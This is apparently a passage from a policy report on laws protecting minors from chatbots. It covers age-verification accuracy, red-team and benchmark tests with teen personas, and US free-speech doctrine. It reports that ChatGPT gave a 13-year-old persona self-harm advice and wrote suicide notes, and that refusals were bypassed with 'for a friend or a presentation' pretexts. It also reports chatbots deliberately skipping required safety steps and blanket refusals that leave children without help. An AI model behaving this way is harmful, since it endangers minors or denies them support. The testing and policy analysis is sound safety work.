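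In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. A company that failed to answer risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day, though the regulator may find it harder to fine a small company with no staff in Australia than to question it. The notices let the regulator examine a company's safeguards before anyone has been hurt, whereas a Californian who sues under SB 243 must already have suffered an injury.

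The codes deal mainly with content, so a chatbot that wrote nothing sexual or dangerous could largely comply even if it persuaded a child to talk to nobody else. Adam's Law and the SAFE KIDS Act address that kind of dependence directly. China's rules for companion chatbots go further and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors.

### A general chatbot that a 15-year-old uses for company

Suppose a 15-year-old girl signs up for a general chatbot to get help with chemistry and enters a birth year that would make her 19. After moving to a new school, she starts talking to it for two and a half hours every evening about how lonely she is. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations and asks how her week went. She has told it that she is in ninth grade. Her phone has her real age, and her parents don't know about the chats.

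| Rule | Does it cover this chatbot? | Does the false birth year defeat it? | What changes for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Probably | Yes, unless the company knows her age from something else | Little, unless she mentions suicide or self-harm |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Probably | No, because her phone passes on her age bracket | Two hours a day, no memory, no encouragement to rely on it |
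| GUARD Act, committee version | Only if it counts as a companion | No | No companionship, and perhaps no chatbot |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Yes | Perhaps not, since she mentioned ninth grade | A parent must consent and may be able to read everything |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Yes | No | Frequent reminders and limits on fostering dependence |
| Australian codes | Yes, if it poses enough risk of harmful content | No, where an age check applies | No sexual or self-harm content, but the evening chats can go on |

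Under SB 243, the company could argue that it built a tool for work and study. But the exemption covers only bots used solely for those purposes, and this one can clearly sustain a relationship. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that SB 243 may cover chatbots not designed purely for social use. But even if the company knew her age, her evening chats are too short to trigger the three-hour reminder.

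The GUARD Act is much harder to apply. In the committee's version, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either shows persistent affection or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The chemistry lessons do not fit that description, but the talks about loneliness may, because a sympathetic reply to a sad teenager is an interaction involving an emotional disclosure. The same product could therefore be a companion during those talks and an ordinary chatbot during the lessons.

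To avoid risking $250,000 per violation, the company could verify every user's age, which would bring back much of what the committee removed from the bill. Or it could train the chatbot to change the subject whenever an unverified user talks about feelings. The girl could still use it as a chemistry tutor, but adults who didn't want to show an identity document would be unable to discuss their feelings with it. A definition limited to products marketed or designed as companions would avoid this problem, but it would not have covered ChatGPT, the chatbot Adam Raine confided in.

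The CHATBOT Act and the SAFE KIDS Act avoid the problem by covering general chatbots, whether or not they are companions. The drawback is that their rules also apply to a boy who uses a chatbot only for chemistry. He would need a parent's consent under the CHATBOT Act and would see a reminder every 30 minutes under the SAFE KIDS Act.

The differences matter most if the girl writes that she no longer wants to live. SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis line whatever her age. Her parents have no linked account through which the company could notify them, so Adam's Law would require it to connect her directly to a crisis line if it judged the danger credible and imminent. The SAFE KIDS Act would require the company to provide support and a referral, and to alert her parents only if they had linked their account or set up controls. Adam's Law has no express exception to its time limits for such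 a conversation. If she wrote the message as her second hour ran out, the company would need to keep the crisis line on her screen after the chat closed.

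## Tests of whether a chatbot protects minors

A 15-year-old who gives a false birth year is protected as a law intends only if the company works out that she is a minor and the chatbot then answers her safely. Each step needs its own test, because safe answers for teenagers don't help her if the company believes she is 19.

### Checking documents, faces and behaviour

The Australian Government has published the results of a trial of more than 60 age-check technologies. These match users to documents, estimate age from physical features such as the face, or infer it from information a service already has.

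A document check compares a verified date of birth with today's date, as the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C* explains. It works as well for someone one day short of 18 as for a 12-year-old, provided the document is genuine and belongs to the user. But some users have no suitable document, and others don't want to share one.

Face-based software estimates age from a photo. The US standards agency NIST tests such software, and in October 2024 a program from the company Yoti had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Errors matter most near the age limit, where one of that size can lead the software to classify a 16-year-old as an adult.

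One remedy, called Challenge 25, is to pass only people who appear to be at least 25. Under this rule, programs in NIST's first test, in 2024, had wrongful pass rates ranging from 4.7% to 35.3%, Biometric Update reported. By May 2026 the best rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. However, many adults aged 18 to 24 fail and have to prove their age another way.

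The Australian trial found a grey zone of two to three years around the cutoff. With an age limit of 16, the software wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*.

Errors are also more common for some groups than others. The trial's final report found no significant disparity between skin tones, but the Guardian's analysis of the data found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be right, since people with the same skin tone can have very different ancestry. A regulator that checked only skin tone might miss such differences in accuracy.

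ChatGPT mainly infers a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general topics of conversation. If the signals are inconclusive, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to a contractor, Persona, which deletes the image within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and saw this check as an invasion of privacy.

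OpenAI gives no error rate in either document. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder, which put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the 12% applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

A test in autumn 2026 suggests that ChatGPT can be slow to recognise a teenager. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, registered accounts as adults and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, with hints such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that no account switched to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may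 be too short for a system that looks for long-term patterns, such as the hours a user is active, but the system shouldn't need those patterns once a user has told it she is 13.

### What a 90% success rate means for 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, including 10 million minors. Its age prediction correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It therefore flags 9 million minors and misses 1 million. It also flags 4.5 million adults, who make up a third of the 13.5 million users flagged.

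A system like this typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score at which protections switch on. Lowering this threshold catches more minors and flags more adults. The first and last rows of this table use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
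|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 2 million | 1.8 million | 18% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Low | 95% | 12% | 500,000 | 10.8 million | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle restricts 2.7 more adults for each extra minor the system catches, and lowering it from middle to low restricts nearly 13 more. The second step may be worth it if a flag only switches off violent role play, but it is much harder to justify if a flag locks people out until they show a passport.

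The share of users who are minors matters just as much. On a homework service with 100 million users, half of them minors, the middle threshold would flag 45 million minors and only 2.5 million adults, so about 5% of those flagged would be adults.

An overall rate also doesn't show which minors a system misses. Suppose 6 million of the minors are 13 to 15 and 4 million are 16 or 17. A system that catches 5.8 million of the younger group and 3.2 million of the older group catches 90% overall, and 800,000 of the million it misses are 16 or 17. A system that missed 800,000 of the younger group and 200,000 of the older group would have the same overall rate but would probably be worse.

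A second check helps adults who were wrongly flagged as minors, but it also lets some minors back into the adult version. If all 9 million flagged minors tried a face check that wrongly passed 1.7% of them, 153,000 would regain access.

### Testers who posed as teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They used 20 prompts for each. ChatGPT gave the depressed girl advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes for her within 72. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was for a friend or a presentation.

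They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API and counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Of the 1,200 answers, 638 (53%) were harmful. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

The 53% figure is weaker evidence about children than the conversations are. The API requests did not come from an account with a 13-year-old's birth date, and few of the prompts mentioned an age, so the figure mostly measures how the model responded to users in general. Some prompts are also ordinary health questions, such as whether steroids make people taller. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity before giving detailed plans for it, such as a diet of 500 calories a day (PBS, 2025).

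The Center found that 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer in the chats, but only 36 did so through the API, even though each was tried there 20 times. It suspects that hidden instructions in the chat product explain the difference. Another possible reason is that in the chats, its researchers argued when ChatGPT refused and took up suggestions it made, as a determined teenager might.

The model in that study, GPT-4o, is long out of date. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed signs of other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025).

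On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Common Sense had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the preceding weeks, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT refused sexual role play and recommended a trusted adult more often than before. But Fowler reports that, among answers clinicians thought should name a crisis resource, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

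Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. That seems to conflict with the 23% of answers that gave a hotline, but Common Sense presumably also counts other kinds of referral. The definition would matter a great deal in law, because 77% of the answers would fail if only a hotline counted.

Parental alerts often failed too. The testers wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Four alerts did arrive for other accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). The company also disclosed that alerts can take several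 hours to start working on a newly linked account. This delay explains some of the failures, but Fowler writes that others happened well after it had passed.

The before-and-after comparison shows that ChatGPT named hotlines less often, but not that the teen version caused this, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it rates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

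### Simulated teenagers

Human testers can hold only a limited number of conversations, so researchers also have one model play the teenager while another grades the answers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covered 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions that differed, for example, in whether the teenager accepted an offer of help. A grading model checked each conversation against up to 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot noticed an indirect sign of suicide risk.

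The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. With a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to take extra care, the rate fell to 24.9%. Failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

These rates are close to a worst case, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. A chatbot that failed 10% of the time in each of nine unrelated versions would fail at least one of them 61% of the time. The real versions share their opening, so the effect is smaller, but 43.3% is still not the chance that any one conversation goes wrong.

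The extra instructions helped most with behaviour they specifically mentioned. The failure rate on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved answers only partly met the criterion. The failure rate on responding to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. It is presumably easier to stop a model from saying "I'm always here for you" than to get it to recognise a risk that a teenager only hints at.

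*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found a similar benefit for ages 7 to 11. Hints that a child was writing improved models' scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Recognising a child therefore improves a model's answers even if the company has no separate product for children.

Other benchmarks cover dangers that involve adults. *CAREBench* (2026) also tests requests from people who want to harm a child, and it found gaps in every leading model it covered. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Chinese, using a scale that combines safety and helpfulness. Every model scored below zero on more than half of the items about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person.

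### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations in the November 2025 tests by Common Sense and Stanford. Arif and colleagues found that quality dropped by up to 0.959 points on a five-point scale during simulated conversations with children.

Longer conversations are more likely to include an unsafe reply partly because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one, even if the chatbot doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on.

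But chatbots can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After fifty warm, agreeable replies, it is likely to write another, and the safety instructions at the start are a small part of the text. An excuse can also keep working. After the Center's researchers said that a request was for a presentation, ChatGPT kept answering with few reminders. A teenager may also reveal a danger piece by piece, so that no single message looks alarming.

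Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit and gave each copy a different next message, so they could separate the effect of pressure from that of conversation length. Without the extra instructions, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness when the teenager kept pushing. When the teenager turned down outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them.

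The researchers also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying. In 6% of cases, a chatbot identified the risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. Respecting a refusal is often right with an adult, but if a 14-year-old is in danger, a good counsellor would probably accept the refusal for the moment and return to the subject later.

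These conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges, whereas Sewell Setzer talked to his Character.AI companion for months. No published test is nearly that long, so a chatbot that passes every test may still not protect a teenager who uses it every night.

### Why refusals are a poor measure of safety

Many child-safety benchmarks count a refusal as a safe answer, so a chatbot that declines everything scores well, even when it refuses to help a child who has just described abuse at home. Refusing everything also earns a high score on some tests of political slant.

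In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Microsoft and Duke University showed chatbot answers to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. One feared that a refusal would teach an isolated child that "you can never reach out for any type of support". In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A filter would not block this message, and a simple refusal would leave the child in the relationship. The practitioners preferred an answer that raised the age gap as a concern.

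They were just as worried about chatbots that helped too readily, for example by naming a place or a dose to a child who might be suicidal. A chatbot can withhold that information but keep talking, ask whether the child is safe and suggest someone to call. A test that records only whether the chatbot refused doesn't distinguish this answer from a bare refusal.

Better scoring requires judgments that professionals disagree about. One practitioner valued answers that gave a helpline, while another thought a child who did not see the relationship as abuse would never call a line with "sexual assault" in its name. The practitioners were also predicting how children would react, and no children took part.

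### What a law could set as a threshold

A legislature could set numerical limits for several of these measures:

| Measure | How an auditor could test it | What the result could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Minors recognised within a set time | Volunteers whose ages the auditor has verified | Misses concentrated in one age or ethnic group |
| Adults wrongly restricted | The same, with adults | Adults who give up and don't appeal |
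| Crisis disclosures that get a referral | Unannounced conversations of varied length | Referrals the child can't or won't use |
| Ordinary health questions refused | Questions that clinicians consider suitable for teenagers | Answers too vague to help |
| Time until a linked parent gets an alert | Staged disclosures on new and old accounts | False alarms, and parents who are the danger |

A law would have to set different limits for different criteria. ChatGPT already refuses explicit sexual role play reliably enough that a law could demand near-perfect results. Common Sense expects at least 95% on the harms it considers most severe. If a law applied the same 95% to all of the criteria that Mock and colleagues used, none of the 18 chatbots would pass, even with the extra instructions.

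Automated grading isn't precise enough to settle close results. When Mock and colleagues compared their grading model with the majority of clinicians on 58 answers, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Clinicians would need to review close results, and the regulator would have to allow for sampling error. Tests must also use the product that teenagers use. Mock and colleagues tested through APIs and wrote their own instructions for teenagers, so their results don't show how well ChatGPT for Teens or its rivals perform.

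### Harm and benefit to young users

None of these tests measures whether a child came to harm. Counting how often a chatbot names a hotline in a crisis doesn't show how many teenagers call it, or how many the chatbot persuades to talk to a parent. Researchers know much more about how young people use AI. Nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults asks it for mental health advice, according to a survey that Mock and colleagues cite. They also note that some teenagers become attached to AI companions, but that it is unclear how common this is or how it affects them.

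Lawsuits and news reports document severe individual cases, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm. News reports also rarely cover cases in which a chatbot talked a teenager out of suicide. Surveys miss many of the children at highest risk. Cha and colleagues point out that research on minors often requires a parent's consent, which makes these children the least likely to take part. They add that children hold back if they doubt that their answers will stay private.

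The companies could learn more than outsiders can. OpenAI introduced the teen version gradually, so some teenagers had it before others. If the company chose the first group at random, researchers could compare the groups' later use, sleep and distress, with consent and strict privacy rules. Suicide is too rare for most such studies to detect a difference, but they could detect changes in loneliness and time spent with friends. A law could require companies to introduce major safeguards this way and give independent researchers the results, although withholding a crisis referral from any child for the sake of a comparison would be wrong.

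## What US courts allow governments to require of chatbots

A legislature that sets a minimum rate of crisis referrals or a maximum rate of uneven political answers still has to defend its law in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal, state and local governments from abridging the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. A law against slanting ChatGPT might therefore violate the Constitution, even though OpenAI would not violate it by slanting the chatbot.

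A judge would usually ask whether a chatbot's answers are speech, whose speech they are, and whether the law is aimed at an opinion, a subject or the way the product works. Courts have settled much of this for newspapers and some of it for social media, but very few rulings concern chatbots.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The best-known ruling came in a case over the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old Character.AI user. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls her suit the first wrongful-death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes.

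On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, reported. The company had compared its characters to video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway thought it had not explained the comparison well enough. She let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other judges.

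The best argument for Conway's doubt is that nobody means what a chatbot writes. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that an LLM generates text by statistical methods, without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to work no human made. This is truer of a single sentence than of the chatbot as a whole, because people decide what kind of answer it should give, as when Anthropic tells Claude how to describe political parties. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects Conway's doubt outright, arguing that words strung together are speech and that the only real question is who is speaking.

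In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) avoids even that question by starting from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before they could receive it. The senders were foreign governments, whose rights were doubtful, but the recipients had rights of their own. A voter might likewise have a right to read ChatGPT's answer about two tax plans, even if the answer has no human author.

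A Georgia court has applied free-speech rules to a chatbot without discussing whether they apply. ChatGPT had falsely called a radio host an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. He lost in May 2025, partly because he could not prove the degree of fault the First Amendment requires of public figures who sue. Another court may soon have to address directly whether free-speech rules apply to chatbots. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

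The closest thing to a 2026 ruling on a chatbot law is a decision about images. Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which alters pictures of real people to make them appear nude, and xAI sued. In September a federal judge refused to block the ban and found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for counting against xAI the almost three months it took to sue. Masnick and Gellis, in *Strict scrutiny stories*, describe the ban as so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional, however nasty the apps are. The ruling came early in the case, so it does not settle whether the ban is valid, and it offers little guidance on written answers.

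### Whose speech it is

Hardly anyone claims that the model itself has rights. *Same old playbook, new target*, by the free-speech group FIRE, bases free-speech protection on the rights of the developers who design a chatbot and the users who write the prompts. FIRE had also supported an early appeal in Garcia's case, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) of "profound implications for free speech".

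Developers rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, because legislators thought the companies were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But a majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, and that the government may not try to "un-bias" the result. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that developers make the same kind of choice when they select a model's training data, decide which outputs to reward and write its instructions.

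In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection still applies when a company leaves the judgment to an AI system. Conway drew on that passage, although the opinion is not binding law.

Barrett's doubt implies that deliberately building a political view into a chatbot gives a developer the strongest claim that the output is its own speech. But deliberate slant is also the main target of the federal buying rule and the FTC's theory of deception.

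### What the law is aimed at

If a law restricts speech based on its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. A law that singles out an opinion is even less likely to pass, because courts almost never allow viewpoint discrimination.

Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and usually applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government must show an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. An ordinary product rule that does not restrict speech needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

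A law banning chatbot answers about elections would target a subject, while one banning answers that criticise the president would target a viewpoint. A law that made every chatbot pause after an hour would target neither, though it would still limit how much people could read. A general requirement of neutrality is harder to classify. Public Knowledge and its co-signers call it viewpoint discrimination, because it would stop every developer from building a view into its chatbot. Even if the requirement treats left and right alike, as a defender could argue, its application would still depend on what the chatbot says, so strict scrutiny would probably apply.

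The U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for a state to avoid strict scrutiny by relabelling speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but lets them support a minor who is exploring either or undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients, challenged the ban. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight of the nine justices, wrote that the First Amendment "is no word game" and that the law discriminated by viewpoint. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

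A state that regulates a chatbot's conversations would therefore gain little by calling them a "product feature". But Gorsuch also listed exceptions that could matter for chatbots, including the long-standing ones for fraud and defamation. Courts are also more lenient when a law requires a seller to disclose factual, noncontroversial information, or when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. He distinguished malpractice suits because the plaintiff has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That distinction may help a parent who sues over a death more than a legislature that bans a kind of conversation.

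The line Conway drew between defects and ideas is hard to apply to a chatbot. Dobson Santiago notes that a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates. But if a chatbot holds a lonely teenager's attention by writing intimate, manipulative messages, the defect is in the messages. Eric Goldman's blog calls the line illusory for every app, while Dobson Santiago would keep it and have judges look at what a rule really targets. Some rules, such as a ban on push notifications at night, clearly regulate design.

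A California ruling gives states another argument. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged as a burden on free speech (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Davila saw such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests. A state could argue that a companion chatbot also reflects the user's mood and wishes, though the comparison is limited because the chatbot writes new text.

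### Compulsory balance in broadcasting and print

The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require balance in broadcasting but not in newspapers. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld a federal order requiring a radio station to give an author free time to reply to an attack it had aired on him. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, and it put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters.

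Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The candidate who sued argued that a few owners now controlled the press, but the Court held that the government could not tell editors what to print.

A chatbot is closer to a newspaper on this point, because it needs no share of the limited radio spectrum. Supporters of compulsory balance could answer that training a leading model is so expensive that a few companies control the field, much as a shortage of frequencies left a few companies in control of broadcasting. The Court heard a similar argument about newspapers in *Tornillo* and was not persuaded, and it later declined to extend *Red Lion*'s reasoning to the internet.

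### Why the government has more freedom as a buyer

An agency that buys a chatbot is choosing a tool for its own work. If a Treasury official uses the chatbot to draft a letter, the letter is the government's speech, and the government may decide its content. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients on abortion.

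The government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. For that reason, the Supreme Court in 2013 struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy against prostitution. Officials also generally may not drop a contractor as punishment for criticism. The Court established that rule in 1996, in the case of a rubbish hauler for a Kansas county who had often criticised the county's board.

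Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard it can be to distinguish punishment from an ordinary purchasing decision. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and each designation went before a different court.

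In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that one of the two designations of Anthropic did not rest on a credible threat. The judge ruled that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's negotiating position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon was justified in citing national security. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates that the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's rejection of contract terms, not to its speech.

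The Pentagon's case is reasonable for a buyer. Eastman (2026) writes in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But refusing to buy from a company is milder than declaring it a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could lead to that label.

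Together, the rulings suggest that a company can lose business for rejecting a term but not for criticising it in public. A company in a dispute will often do both, and a judge has to work out which one the officials were reacting to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) notes that the majority in Washington also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. Any developer that updates its models has some of this ability, and the federal buying rule relies on it when agencies ask vendors to correct a slant. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

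### A neutrality clause in a government contract

The law probably allows an agency to require, by contract, even-handed answers from a chatbot it buys. An agency would struggle to do its work if it had to accept whatever political slant a vendor's model had. Public Knowledge and its co-signers, who want the FTC to withdraw its whole draft on deception, concede that the federal buying rule "may well be permissible" for models the government procures.

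Critics can point out that the order behind the rule is one-sided, since the ideas it lists as objectionable, such as "critical race theory" and "systemic racism", are all associated with the left. Courts would probably strike down a law that applied to everyone if it were one-sided in this way. One-sidedness matters less in a contract, because a government may favor some messages in its own work.

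A better objection is that the clause could affect the public. If separate versions cost too much, a vendor may satisfy the government by changing the chatbot that everyone uses. The clause would then influence speech outside the contract, as the AIDS condition did. The government would answer that its clause covers only what it buys and that the vendor chose to change the public version to save money. No court has decided whether such indirect pressure is unconstitutional. A clause that openly set rules for the vendor's public chatbot would be much harder to defend.

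### Compulsory political audits

Senator Blackburn's bill would require audits whether or not a company sells to the government, so the government could not defend them as conditions of a purchase. Supporters could argue instead that the bill requires only an audit and a report, and does not dictate what any chatbot writes. Governments already require audits of company accounts, and the exception for factual disclosures might cover figures on a chatbot's behaviour.

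Whether the government can require an audit depends largely on what the auditor must report. Others can check a finding that a chatbot refused 4% of requests from one side and 9% from the other, but a finding that it "discriminates against conservatives" is a judgment about the right balance of opinion, which under *Moody* is not the government's to make. Judges have often been suspicious of laws that compel statements on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police hate speech and disinformation. A year later, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made such companies tell minors about the health effects of their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

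The exception also applies only to commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale. Szóka and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answers generally fall outside it, apart from cases such as product recommendations in which the company has a hidden financial interest. A court would have to decide whether a report about those answers is commercial when the answers are not. No court has ruled on a compulsory political audit of a chatbot. A law that required companies to disclose refusal rates and test methods, but not a verdict on bias, would have a better chance of being upheld.

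### Equal treatment of news outlets

If Congress adopted a rule like Germany's and forbade chatbots to discriminate among news outlets, the government's lawyers would probably rely on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997) more than on *Red Lion*. In *Turner*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a law that made cable companies carry local stations. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what the stations said and a cable company controlled what reached its subscribers' homes. If most people got their news through two or three chatbots, the companies behind them would have similar power.

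An AI company would reply that users can switch chatbots in seconds, which cable subscribers could not do, and that choosing sources is an editorial decision. *Tornillo* and *Moody* support the second argument. So does *Zhang v. Baidu*, a 2014 ruling in New York. Activists had complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu left pro-democracy writing out of its US results, and the judge held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice. An American company whose chatbot never cited a conservative newspaper could invoke the same case.

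The rule's wording would matter too. A rule requiring balance between left-wing and right-wing outlets depends on what they publish. So does a rule that favours reliable outlets, because an official or a court would have to judge their accuracy. Congress could more easily defend in court a ban on excluding publishers that refuse a licensing deal. Szóka and colleagues point out that the majority in *Moody* named competition law as a legitimate way to give people access to many sources.

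No court has decided whether a model's choice of sources is an editorial judgment. The Court in *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a company that describes its search as purely automatic might weaken its own defence. NewsGuard's appeal against the FTC could clarify how far the government may restrict the use of reliability ratings, although that case is about advertising.

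### Age limits

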